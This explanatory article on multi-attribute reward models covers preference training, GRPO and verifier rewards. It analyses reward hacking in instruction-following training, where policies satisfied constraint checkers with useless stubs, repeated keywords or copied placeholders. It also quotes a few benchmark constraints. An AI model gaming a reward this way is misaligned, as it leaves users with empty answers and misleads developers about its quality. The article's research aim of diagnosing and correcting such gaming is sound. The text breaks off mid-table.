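# Multi-attribute reward models: scoring usefulness as well as instruction-following

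## What a reward model learns, and the two things an instruction asks for

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to represent how good the answer is. Developers use it to train a language model, which they call the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A multi-attribute reward model returns several numbers, one for each property of the answer that its builders care about, such as correctness or wordiness, and a formula combines them into a single reward.

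One reason to give a response more than one score is that people can ask for more than one thing in a single instruction. Someone who types "Explain why the sky is blue. Include exactly five numbers." wants an explanation that also meets a condition. An answer could include exactly five numbers without explaining anything, and whether training discourages that answer depends on what the reward measures.

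### From labels to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, to carry out instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Each pair is a preference label, a record that a rater found one answer better than another.

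The reward model itself began as a language model of 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues removed its last layer, the one that produces the next word, and trained what remained to output a single number. No rater ever supplied that number. Training infers it from the pairs, by means of a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

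Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 82 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

Training compares this prediction with the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.20 if the rater picked A and about 1.70 if the rater picked B. The algorithm then shifts the two scores to lower the loss, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the response the rater did not pick. In this example, a label that contradicts the prediction (0.82) therefore shifts the scores about four and a half times as much as one that confirms it (0.18).

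The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores until answers written by their contractors averaged 0. A score of 2 means little in isolation. Comparing scores across prompts is also risky, because the raters only compared answers to the same prompt.

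A reward model's scores depend on the question that the raters answered. If the raters pick the better answer overall, the score blends accuracy, tone, length and obedience in whatever proportions they applied. If they pick the answer that obeys the instructions more closely, the score predicts obedience, and there is no reason to expect it to track anything else. The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 per cent.

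### From a score to a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires N times as much text generation but no training. Selection can also supply training data. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a language model generates N revisions of a draft based on a person's written comments, a scoring function picks the revision that best incorporates the comments, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the selected revisions. In any such selection, the top-scoring answer is more likely than chance to be one that the scorer overrates. A larger N produces more good answers, but also more answers that the scorer overrates.

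Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In InstructGPT, the policy received a customer's prompt, wrote one answer and received one reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization) then made the answer more probable if its reward was higher than a second network had predicted, and less probable if it was lower. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough can find answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

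A short program can check some properties of an answer, such as how many numbers it contains, without a learned model. Such a program is a verifier, and researchers call using its output as reward "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied the idea to instructions under the name IF-RLVR. They took instructions from a public dataset, appended one or more checkable conditions to each, and rewarded the policy for every condition its answer met. In the simplest version, each verifier returns 1 or 0 and the reward is the average, so an answer that meets two of three conditions earns 0.67. They also allow a separate weight for each condition.

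A verifier takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and does not depend on raters who may disagree. But it measures only the property its programmer specified rather than predicting human judgement, so the answer's other qualities do not affect the reward. A learned reward model can fail in a different way, by learning a crude version of what raters like. Findings about verifier rewards therefore do not automatically apply to learned ones.

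Pyatkin and colleagues trained their policies with GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which does without PPO's second network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in their experiments, and the algorithm judges each against the rest of the group. In the usual form, the advantage of answer i, meaning the amount by which training should favour it, is

advantage(i) = (reward(i) − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

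Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass a verifier and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer has one of about −0.58, so the update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

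GRPO accepts any reward, from a verifier or from a learned model. It compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so it doesn't account for how good the group is as a whole. It reinforces a poor answer whenever that answer's reward is above the average, and it treats two answers with equal rewards the same, however much they differ in ways the reward doesn't measure.

### Request and constraints

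*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical prompt into a request, which states the task, and one or more constraints, which set conditions on the answer. "Explain why the sky is blue" is a request, and "Include exactly five numbers" is a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues make the same distinction between a task and its output constraints. In one of their tests, the user first makes the request and, after the model answers, asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint.

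A constraint is hard if a program can check it, and soft if checking it takes judgement, as with "keep the tone friendly". Many hard constraints in this sense are easy to meet, but some are difficult. For example, one in the test set of Pyatkin and colleagues requires two declarative sentences for every question.

Compliance is whether the answer meets the stated constraints. Usefulness is how well it serves the request and the need behind it. Yoon and colleagues call these Constraint Satisfaction and Response Quality, and measure them separately. They use verifiers to check the constraints. For quality, they prompt strong language models to rate from 1 to 10 how well the answer deals with the request.

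The two overlap, because people mostly add constraints to get a more useful answer, as Pyatkin and colleagues note. If an invitation has to fit into a text message, a four-paragraph invitation breaks the length limit and also doesn't meet the sender's need. Other constraints make the request harder to fulfill, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A recipe that follows this rule may be hard to cook from, while a cook could make the dessert from one that breaks it by repeating "mascarpone" and "add". They found that many models prioritized the task in such cases, while models trained with IF-RLVR tended to prioritize the constraint.

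Separate scores for usefulness and compliance can show which of these has happened. Because the two overlap, there has to be a convention for scoring them. The simplest is to rate usefulness against the request and its purpose, ignoring the constraint, and to count the constraint only in the compliance score.

### What developers mean by following an instruction

Early work in this area already treated an instruction as more than its wording. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted models to act on the user's intention, including explicit intentions, such as having instructions followed, and implicit ones, such as not being misled or insulted. They told their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. They acknowledged that the contractors had not written most of the prompts and so could misjudge what the writer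 intended.

On the evaluation form, labelers gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and separately marked whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. The reward model learned only from the overall rankings and returned a single number, which did not separate compliance from quality.

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 edition treated misreading a task as a safety risk, giving the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses every file on it. The current edition, of 29 October 2026, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. In the accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive and exercise judgement where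 those instructions give no guidance.

That does not mean a model may substitute its own idea of what the user needs. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI thinks that models that apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that models that secretly decide what a person really wants become paternalistic. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example of the remedy. A model helping somebody compare job offers may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier, provided that it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it.

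The model must still obey stated limits. Clubic describes a case in which the model books a business trip with a 4,000-dollar cap and a 24-hour deadline, and must not exceed either even if doing so would serve the user. In another case, a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

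These cases settle the two ends of the range but give less guidance on the middle. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, where he compares the new text with the old. He finds the two editions close in philosophy and in practice, but objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples give little help with difficult cases. The invented bereavement looks like one of the easier examples, since the rule against lying decides it without any weighing of letter against purpose. A prompt that asks for an explanation and five numbers is more ordinary but harder in this respect, because when an answer can deliver only one of them in full, somebody has to decide how much each is worth.

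Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also relies on a written statement of principles, its constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens OpenAI's revision to that approach. It also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods. Training can move a policy towards the aim stated in such a document only if the reward measures that aim.

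### Four answers to one prompt

This example uses four invented answers to the prompt from the beginning, "Explain why the sky is blue. Include exactly five numbers." A rater scores each answer's usefulness from 0 (no help) to 4 (a full and clear explanation). A verifier scores compliance as 1 if the answer contains exactly five numbers in digits and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | What it contains | Usefulness | Compliance |
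|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Sunlight spans wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres. Air scatters short wavelengths most: blue light at 450 nanometres scatters about 6 times as strongly as red light at 700, so blue reaches us from the whole sky." | 3 | 1 |
| B | The same explanation, plus why the sky is not violet and why sunsets are red, with eight numbers in all | 4 | 0 |
| C | "3, 8, 15, 22, 40" | 0 | 1 |
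| D | "The sky is blue because of the way sunlight behaves in the air." | 1 | 0 |

Answer C resembles a real model's output. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, the same request with and without a constraint that called for exactly five numbers. Without the constraint, the model wrote a substantive explanation, which the judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With it, the model wrote only the word "No." and the digits from 0 to 4. The judges rated this answer 2.00, but the verifier gave it full marks.

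Ranked by usefulness, the four answers run B, A, D, C. Ranked by compliance, A and C tie for first, and B and D tie for last. Almost everyone would agree that A is the best reply to the prompt as written, but usefulness alone ranks it second, and compliance alone ranks it no higher than C, a row of digits. The order of the other three is debatable. A reader who wanted to understand the sky would clearly prefer B to C, but software that accepts only exactly five numbers could use neither B nor D.

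## Why a compliance score rewards useless answers

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B, C and D as one GRPO group, and the verifier's compliance score is the only reward. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so A and C each have an advantage of +1, while B and D each have an advantage of −1. Training therefore reinforces C, a row of digits, as strongly as A, a good explanation with five numbers. It also penalizes B, the fullest explanation, as strongly as D, which explains almost nothing. If the rater's usefulness scores were the reward instead, the advantages would be +1.26 for B, +0.63 for A, −0.63 for D and −1.26 for C.

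The verifier's output is correct in every case, even for C. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A prompt asks for a blog post title wrapped in double angle brackets, and the verifier checks the answer for a pair of these brackets. A model can pass by returning the word "title" in brackets, copied from the prompt, without writing a title.

But A also passes, so a single update doesn't explain why a policy would come to write answers like C rather than like A. That depends on how often each kind of answer passes.

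### The drift towards stubs

A stub is an answer with the required form and almost no content. Suppose, for illustration, that a full answer meets a hard constraint 20 per cent of the time and a stub meets it 90 per cent of the time. In a group of eight full answers and eight stubs, on average 1.6 of the full answers and 7.2 of the stubs pass. A full answer then has an average advantage of about −0.70 and a stub one of about +0.70. The update reinforces the full answers that pass, but most fail, so it makes full answers less likely overall.

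Stubs can take over even if they start out rare. A cruder form of training than GRPO would keep only the answers that pass and teach the policy to imitate them. If the policy begins with 5 stubs in every 100 answers, 4.5 of the stubs and 19 of the 95 full answers pass, so stubs make up 19 per cent of the answers kept. Each round multiplies the odds of a stub by 4.5, the ratio of the two pass rates, so the share rises to 52, 83 and then 96 per cent over the next three rounds. GRPO takes smaller steps, but the same difference in pass rates drives them.

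This calculation holds the pass rates fixed, but in real training a policy can also learn to write full answers that meet the constraint. If the pass rate of full answers climbs to 90 per cent, they score the same as stubs and the drift stops. The result depends on whether the policy learns to comply in full faster than it learns to leave things out. If full answers meet an easy constraint 95 per cent of the time and stubs meet it 99 per cent of the time, each round multiplies the odds of a stub by only 1.04, so there is hardly any drift. By this mechanism, usefulness should fall most where the constraint is hardest.

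Training can also produce stubs even if the policy writes none at first. Some constraints apply to every word, such as one in the test set of Pyatkin and colleagues that requires each word to contain a consonant cluster. If each word meets such a rule 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 100-word answer passes 13 per cent of the time, a 50-word answer 36 per cent and a 10-word answer 82 per cent. Every cut in length raises the expected reward, so training can gradually shorten the answers until little remains.

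Short answers are only one way to pass a compliance check without being useful. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires an answer of at least 972 words that includes certain keywords and highlights at least six sections. The policy responded with the keywords in bold, repeated over and over. Guo and colleagues observed four patterns: copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries, repeating a word or character to reach a count, and copying section markers with nothing between them.

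Once the policy produces mostly stubs, the reward provides no incentive to return to useful answers, because a useful answer that complies earns the same reward as a stub that passes.

### The term that the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues describe the omission with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the answer. The probability of an answer given both request and constraint is

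p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the most probable answer is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The compliance term, log p(c | y, x), measures whether the answer satisfies the constraint. The likelihood term, log p(y | x), measures how probable the answer is given the request alone. For the request about the sky, the compliance term is log 1, or 0, for both A and C, and minus infinity for B and D, which break the constraint. Only the likelihood term separates A from C, because a row of five digits is a very improbable reply to "Explain why the sky is blue". A verifier reward stands in for the compliance term but leaves out the likelihood term.

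Yoon and colleagues estimate the likelihood term by averaging the log-probabilities that the original policy, before reinforcement learning, assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. In one of their examples, the request is to explain relativistic speed and the constraint is to end every sentence with an emoji. The original policy wrote a list of short statements about time dilation, length contraction and so on, which averaged −1.25. After training on the verifier reward, the policy wrote one vague sentence about objects that move close to the speed of light, then remarked that every sentence ends with an emoji. This answer averaged −5.05. The two averages correspond to typical probabilities per token of about 29 per cent and 0.6 per cent.

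Likelihood is not the same as usefulness, because an original answer can be better than a bland one but much less probable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, their policy learned to repeat predictable phrases. The decomposition is more helpful for explaining what is missing than for showing how to replace it.

### What happens to attributes that a reward omits

The same problem has a more general form that doesn't involve language. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine that optimizes a proxy, a stand-in for the person's goals that includes only some of those attributes. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Resources are finite, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute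 also has a lowest possible value.

Their first theorem states that if optimization settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so optimization could not have settled at that state.

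Neth gives a numerical example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Let x and y be the amounts of two good things, such as happiness and beauty, and let true utility be x + y. Neither amount can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of about 6.64. A machine that maximizes x alone reaches an x of about 4.25 and a y of 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, even though the machine destroyed all of y.

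Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy can push utility below any given level. The proof requires two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth objects that the first condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can do damage in those cases too. Neth also objects that without the second condition, the theorem doesn't show that utility falls at all.

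Neth's objection matters for reward models because usefulness is scored from 0 to 4. An answer can be useless, or even harm someone by misleading them, but its score can't fall below 0, so the theorem about unlimited loss doesn't apply. The theorem about omitted attributes does apply, but only while leaving content out raises the pass rate over many prompts, because training can then raise that rate by making answers less useful. A policy gains nothing by stripping content from an answer that already passes, since the verifier's reward for a single answer stops at 1. Where full answers pass as reliably as answers with little content, as they nearly do with easy constraints, usefulness and compliance don't compete, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a loss of usefulness.

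Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests including usefulness in the reward. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that would achieve. The proxies it studies include all the attributes people care about but may weight them differently. If people value 2a + b and the machine maximizes a + 2b, it may produce far too much b. In the paper's example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Under some weightings, the agent does best by sacrificing satisfaction completely, even though satisfaction still counts as good. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, and say that they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one.

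They also point out that optimizing a proxy of this kind leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. A compliance score doesn't guarantee this. A complies as well as C and is more useful, so any reward that increases with both attributes ranks A above C, whatever the weights. The weights determine how A compares with B, and B with C.

### What happened to policies trained on compliance

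Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO and verifier rewards to further train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open language model. Its developers had already trained it with DPO (direct preference optimization), which adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues then tested the resulting model on two sets of constraints. IFEval contains 25 types of constraint, all of which also appeared in the training data. IFBench, which they built, has 300 prompts, which add constraints of 58 new types to real users' requests.

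Compliance rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench, so what the policy learned carried over to constraints it had never seen. Over the same training, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language-model judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Scores on tests with definite answers fell much less, from 84.3 to 83.2 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 68.7 to 66.4 on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The policy seems to have kept most of its knowledge but become worse at writing answers that the judge preferred. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other tests as slight, which is fair for mathematics, but the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third.

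They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer dealt with the prompt without its constraint. The original policy scored higher than the trained one on both IFEval and IFBench.

Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training in five settings. They used two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They trained on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They tested every policy three times on IFBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of its answers from 1 to 10. Average compliance rose from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent, but quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

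ComplexBench, another of their tests, scores each answer using specific questions and groups the results, with usefulness and factual accuracy in one group and format and length in another.

| Policy | Usefulness and accuracy, before → after | Format and length, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.09 → 40.93 | 50.70 → 50.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | 54.86 → 50.91 | 51.47 → 55.10 |
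| Qwen3-4B | 60.31 → 52.64 | 55.59 → 55.97 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 63.27 → 62.60 | 57.72 → 63.07 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.89 → 49.99 | 51.43 → 55.35 |

Usefulness fell in all five settings, and format improved in four. The smallest model without reasoning lost about ten points of usefulness, while the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning lost less than one. The latter also improved on six of the nine measures that Yoon and colleagues took from ComplexBench and two similar benchmarks, whereas the former improved on none. This would fit the drift mechanism if reasoning helps a policy write full answers that pass, but with only five settings that is only a guess. It is also unclear how a much larger model would behave under the same training.

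The effect varied by type of constraint, as the mechanism predicts. Yoon and colleagues sorted the IFBench constraints into types and found that the original policies did worst on those that govern individual words. Training on verifier rewards improved compliance most on these constraints, but it also reduced quality most and made the answers much shorter. Pyatkin and colleagues' results are consistent with the finding on compliance. Their Tülu 3 policy rose from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent on word constraints, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 per cent on counting constraints.

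The evidence on released models is less controlled. Yoon and colleagues compared three matched pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, a family of open models, from before and after reinforcement learning. In each pair, the later checkpoint complied more often, but its answers were of lower quality and less probable given the request alone. The reinforcement learning also covered tasks other than constraints, so these pairs can't show that the verifier reward for constraints caused the decline.

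Yoon and colleagues also tested current frontier models on IFBench, measuring quality by the average rating of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models with higher compliance tended to have lower quality. To check whether these models were simply weaker, the researchers gave every model the requests without the constraints, and all of them received high ratings. Adding the constraints back reduced quality most in the models with the highest compliance. This is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways, and outsiders mostly don't know what rewards their developers used. But the high ratings without constraints rule out the explanation that the high-compliance models couldn't answer the requests.

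The usual penalty on drift from the starting policy doesn't solve this problem, because it holds back every change in the policy, including the change the training is meant to produce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem they study disappears if the machine holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the penalty is a rough attempt at something similar. Yoon and colleagues varied the penalty's strength when training the smallest Qwen3 model. At the standard setting, compliance rose from 22.22 to 41.44 per cent, while quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. With a penalty 50 times as strong, quality stayed at 3.98, but compliance reached only 23.00 per cent.

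### How much of the loss is a fair price

Some of the lost quality isn't a failure, because someone who asks for a story in which every word contains only one type of vowel should expect a worse story. Some constraints in IFBench even forbid an answer to the request. One reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and another tells the model to repeat the request with one word changed and not to answer it. A model that obeys these constraints perfectly will correctly get a very low rating for how well it dealt with the request. Pyatkin and colleagues report that they checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the task or only the constraint, but these constraints are hard to reconcile with that aim. Their training set contains similar ones, so a policy trained on it receives some reward for ignoring requests.

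The judging method may make the loss in quality look larger than it is. The judges in both studies received nearly the same instructions, which list depth among the criteria and ask whether the answer covers the topic thoroughly, so short answers do badly on that criterion. The smallest Qwen3 model's average answer length fell from 485 to 152 tokens, so some of the drop in quality could reflect a judge's preference for longer text. The judge also rates the answer against the request alone, so it may mark down an odd format that the user had asked for. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge used for the average declines over the five settings, while the frontier comparison also used two others.

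Several results are hard to explain in these ways. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, even though its requests carry no appended constraint. Quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the original policy had already met the constraint. In one case, the user asked what a piece of code does and wanted no word to appear more than five times. The original policy met the constraint with a three-sentence explanation of the function and received a 7. The trained policy answered only "config" and received a 1, and that answer is clearly a failure whether or not the judge favors longer responses.

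When Yoon and colleagues added the likelihood of the answer to the reward in a limited way, their policies averaged 34.64 per cent compliance, with quality at 4.59. About 8 points of the gain in compliance therefore required no loss of quality on average. The verifier reward alone raised compliance by about 18 points, and whether the other 10 require some loss of quality remains open.

To measure shortcuts without quality ratings, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts that each invite a particular shortcut, such as copying a placeholder, and programs that detect it. The traps are not used in training, so the policy has no incentive to evade them. A policy took a shortcut on 14.53 per cent of trap prompts, and on 7.60 per cent when the reward also required the answer to fulfil the intent of the instruction. The programs will miss any kind of empty answer that nobody thought to check for.

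### Learned reward models

All of these policies learned from verifiers, and Guo and colleagues also used a language model as a judge. A reward model trained on compliance labels should have the same weakness because of the labels themselves.

Suppose raters see pairs of the four answers about the sky and answer only the question "Which follows the instructions better?", which they take to be about the five numbers. They pick A over B, and they pick C over B. Between A and C they have nothing to go on, so if the form requires a choice, about half will pick each. Write d for r(A) − r(C), the difference between the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average loss on these labels is

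−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at d = 2. Training therefore brings the two scores closer together, and adding more of these labels only makes them more nearly equal. The model learns to give A and C the same score and to score both above B, just as the verifier does.

Real compliance labels would probably also contain some information about usefulness. "Explain why the sky is blue" is an instruction too, and many raters would choose A over C because C doesn't follow it. The amount of this information would vary from rater to rater, and nobody has measured it. Compliance can also correlate with quality by accident. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models and checked them with verifiers. Qwen-72B met every constraint in 26 per cent of cases and the much smaller Llama3-8b in 6 per cent. In pairs built from such answers,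 the compliant one comes more often from the stronger model, so a reward model could pick up signs of good writing that the label wasn't meant to measure. Relying on this would be risky, because a policy under training produces its own stubs, which look nothing like those five models' answers, and the correlation may not hold for them.

There is little direct evidence on whether a compliance score rewards useless answers. Neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues trained a reward model on compliance labels and then trained a policy against it. In the closest experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues used DPO to train policies on 31,751 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair met every constraint and the other did not. From the same starting model, DPO produced lower compliance than GRPO (79.67 against 89.65 per cent on IFEval, and 29.3 against 30.6 on IFBench). They compared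 the two methods only on compliance, so the experiment does not show whether learning from compliance pairs also makes answers less useful.

There is somewhat better evidence that policies exploit learned reward models in general. Neth cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained against a simplified reward model and found that the proxy score kept rising after the true score began to fall. Their experiments show that using a learned reward model does not by itself prevent exploitation, but they do not show what a compliance label in particular would do.

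A reward model trained to judge more than compliance can make up for some of what the verifier misses. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a general preference model's score to the verifier's, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 31.6 instead of 21.3, but compliance on IFBench dropped to 30.

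## Choosing the attributes and writing the rating guidelines

A reward model can't learn a separate compliance score, however many labels it is trained on, unless the rating form includes a question about compliance alone. For example, two public datasets from 2023, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, each have an attribute that sounds like compliance but mixes it with other qualities.

### HelpSteer's five attributes

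*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that Nvidia built because ordinary preference labels don't record why a rater preferred an answer. A model trained on such labels may simply learn to prefer longer answers. About 200 contractors rated 37,120 answers on five attributes, each from 0 to 4.

| Attribute | What the rater judges | A rating of 0 | A rating of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
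| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Fits the spirit of the prompt completely |
| Correctness | Whether it is free of mistakes and invented facts, and covers everything required | All false, irrelevant, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, complete, with the task fully done |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
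| Complexity | How sophisticated its language is | A child could understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How wordy it is, given what the user expects | As concise as it can be | Lengthy, with many extra details |

Correctness is the attribute closest to compliance. Its definition includes "The response covers everything required in the instruction", which applies to constraints. But it also covers factual accuracy and completeness. In one of the examples that Wang and colleagues gave their raters, the task is to write a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light from screens. One answer copies only the first sentence of the passage. It contains no error, yet its correctness is 1. It omits most of the content and has one sentence instead of two, and the rating doesn't show how much each fault lowered the score.

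*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes for a second dataset and added check boxes under correctness. The boxes covered false information, irrelevant information, missing key information and failure to deal with a false premise, but not broken constraints. In an example from the new guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness. The second answer never says yes or no. If it lost the point for that, breaking the constraint lowered its helpfulness score but not its correctness score. A model trained on these ratings would have no single output that measures whether an answer follows instructions.

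### UltraFeedback's four attributes

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on four attributes:

- Instruction-following: the answer doesn't deviate from the requirements.
- Helpfulness: it gives useful and correct information that addresses the problem.
- Truthfulness: it agrees with the instruction and with real-world knowledge, and doesn't contradict itself.
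- Honesty: it expresses uncertainty where the model doesn't know.

GPT-4 rated four answers to the same prompt together, using a written description of each score, and had to give a reason for every rating.

Under the instruction-following template, GPT-4 must consider both the "task goal" (the request) and the "restrictions" (the constraints). One of the template's two descriptions of a 3 is an answer that meets either the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other. Of the four answers about the blue sky, B explains the sky fully but has eight numbers, so it meets the goal and neglects the restriction. C, the row of five digits, meets the restriction and neglects the goal, so both answers are a 3 under the template.

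The instruction-following attribute also measures depth. Cui and colleagues print GPT-4's ratings of four answers to a question about the best time to take vitamin D, which included no constraints. GPT-4 gave 3 to a short answer because it lacked detail, 4 to a somewhat longer one for the same reason, and 5 to two long ones. A policy trained on this attribute would learn to write more, whether or not the user had set constraints.

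Some evidence still suggests that separate ratings are worth collecting. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, each mixed with other public data. The model trained on averaged ratings agreed with human preferences 71.0 per cent of the time over four test sets, compared with 69.9 per cent for the other model. Most of the gap came from one test set. GPT-4 was also shown four answers side by side for the separate ratings but only one at a time for the overall score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rating attributes separately.

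### A form that separates compliance from usefulness

A form can isolate compliance by asking raters a yes/no question about each constraint, then having them rate usefulness against the request alone, and then asking which of two answers they prefer overall. All three kinds of question have precedents in the InstructGPT labelling and in the tests by Yoon and colleagues.

The yes/no questions should repeat the constraints and add nothing. The prompt about the sky has one question, "Does the answer contain exactly five numbers?" A verifier answers questions about hard constraints, and a rater or a judge answers questions about soft ones. The guidelines have to specify how to count, for instance whether the word "five" is a number, and the verifier has to follow the same rule as the people. A prompt with three constraints gets three questions, because a single rating for "follows the constraints"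 would leave each rater to decide how bad it is to miss one of three.

For usefulness, the rater ideally sees the prompt with the constraints removed. The HelpSteer descriptions of helpfulness work well as anchors with small changes: 0 for no help, 1 for an answer that is usable in a small way, 2 for one that partly misses the goal, 3 for one that mostly meets it, and 4 for one that meets it completely. Hiding the constraints creates some difficulties that the guidelines must deal with:

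- The user may have asked for an odd format. Raters should ignore unusual formatting unless it makes the answer harder to use. If it does, the rating should fall, because that is the price of the constraint and the reward model should learn it.
- A constraint may carry the purpose. For the invitation that has to fit into a text message, the version shown to the rater should read "write an invitation to send as a text message" and leave out only the character limit.
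- A constraint may forbid an answer to the request, as some in IFBench do. The usefulness rating then means nothing, and the rater should flag the prompt and skip it. The HelpSteer2 raters already skipped prompts that contained personal information or required coding.

Raters give their overall preference last, with the full prompt in view. This is the only judgment that records how they weigh compliance against usefulness. They should be able to mark a tie, since forcing a choice between equally good responses only adds noise.

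With this form, a reader who wants to understand the sky might label the four answers as follows.

| Answer | Exactly five numbers? | Usefulness | Preferred overall to |
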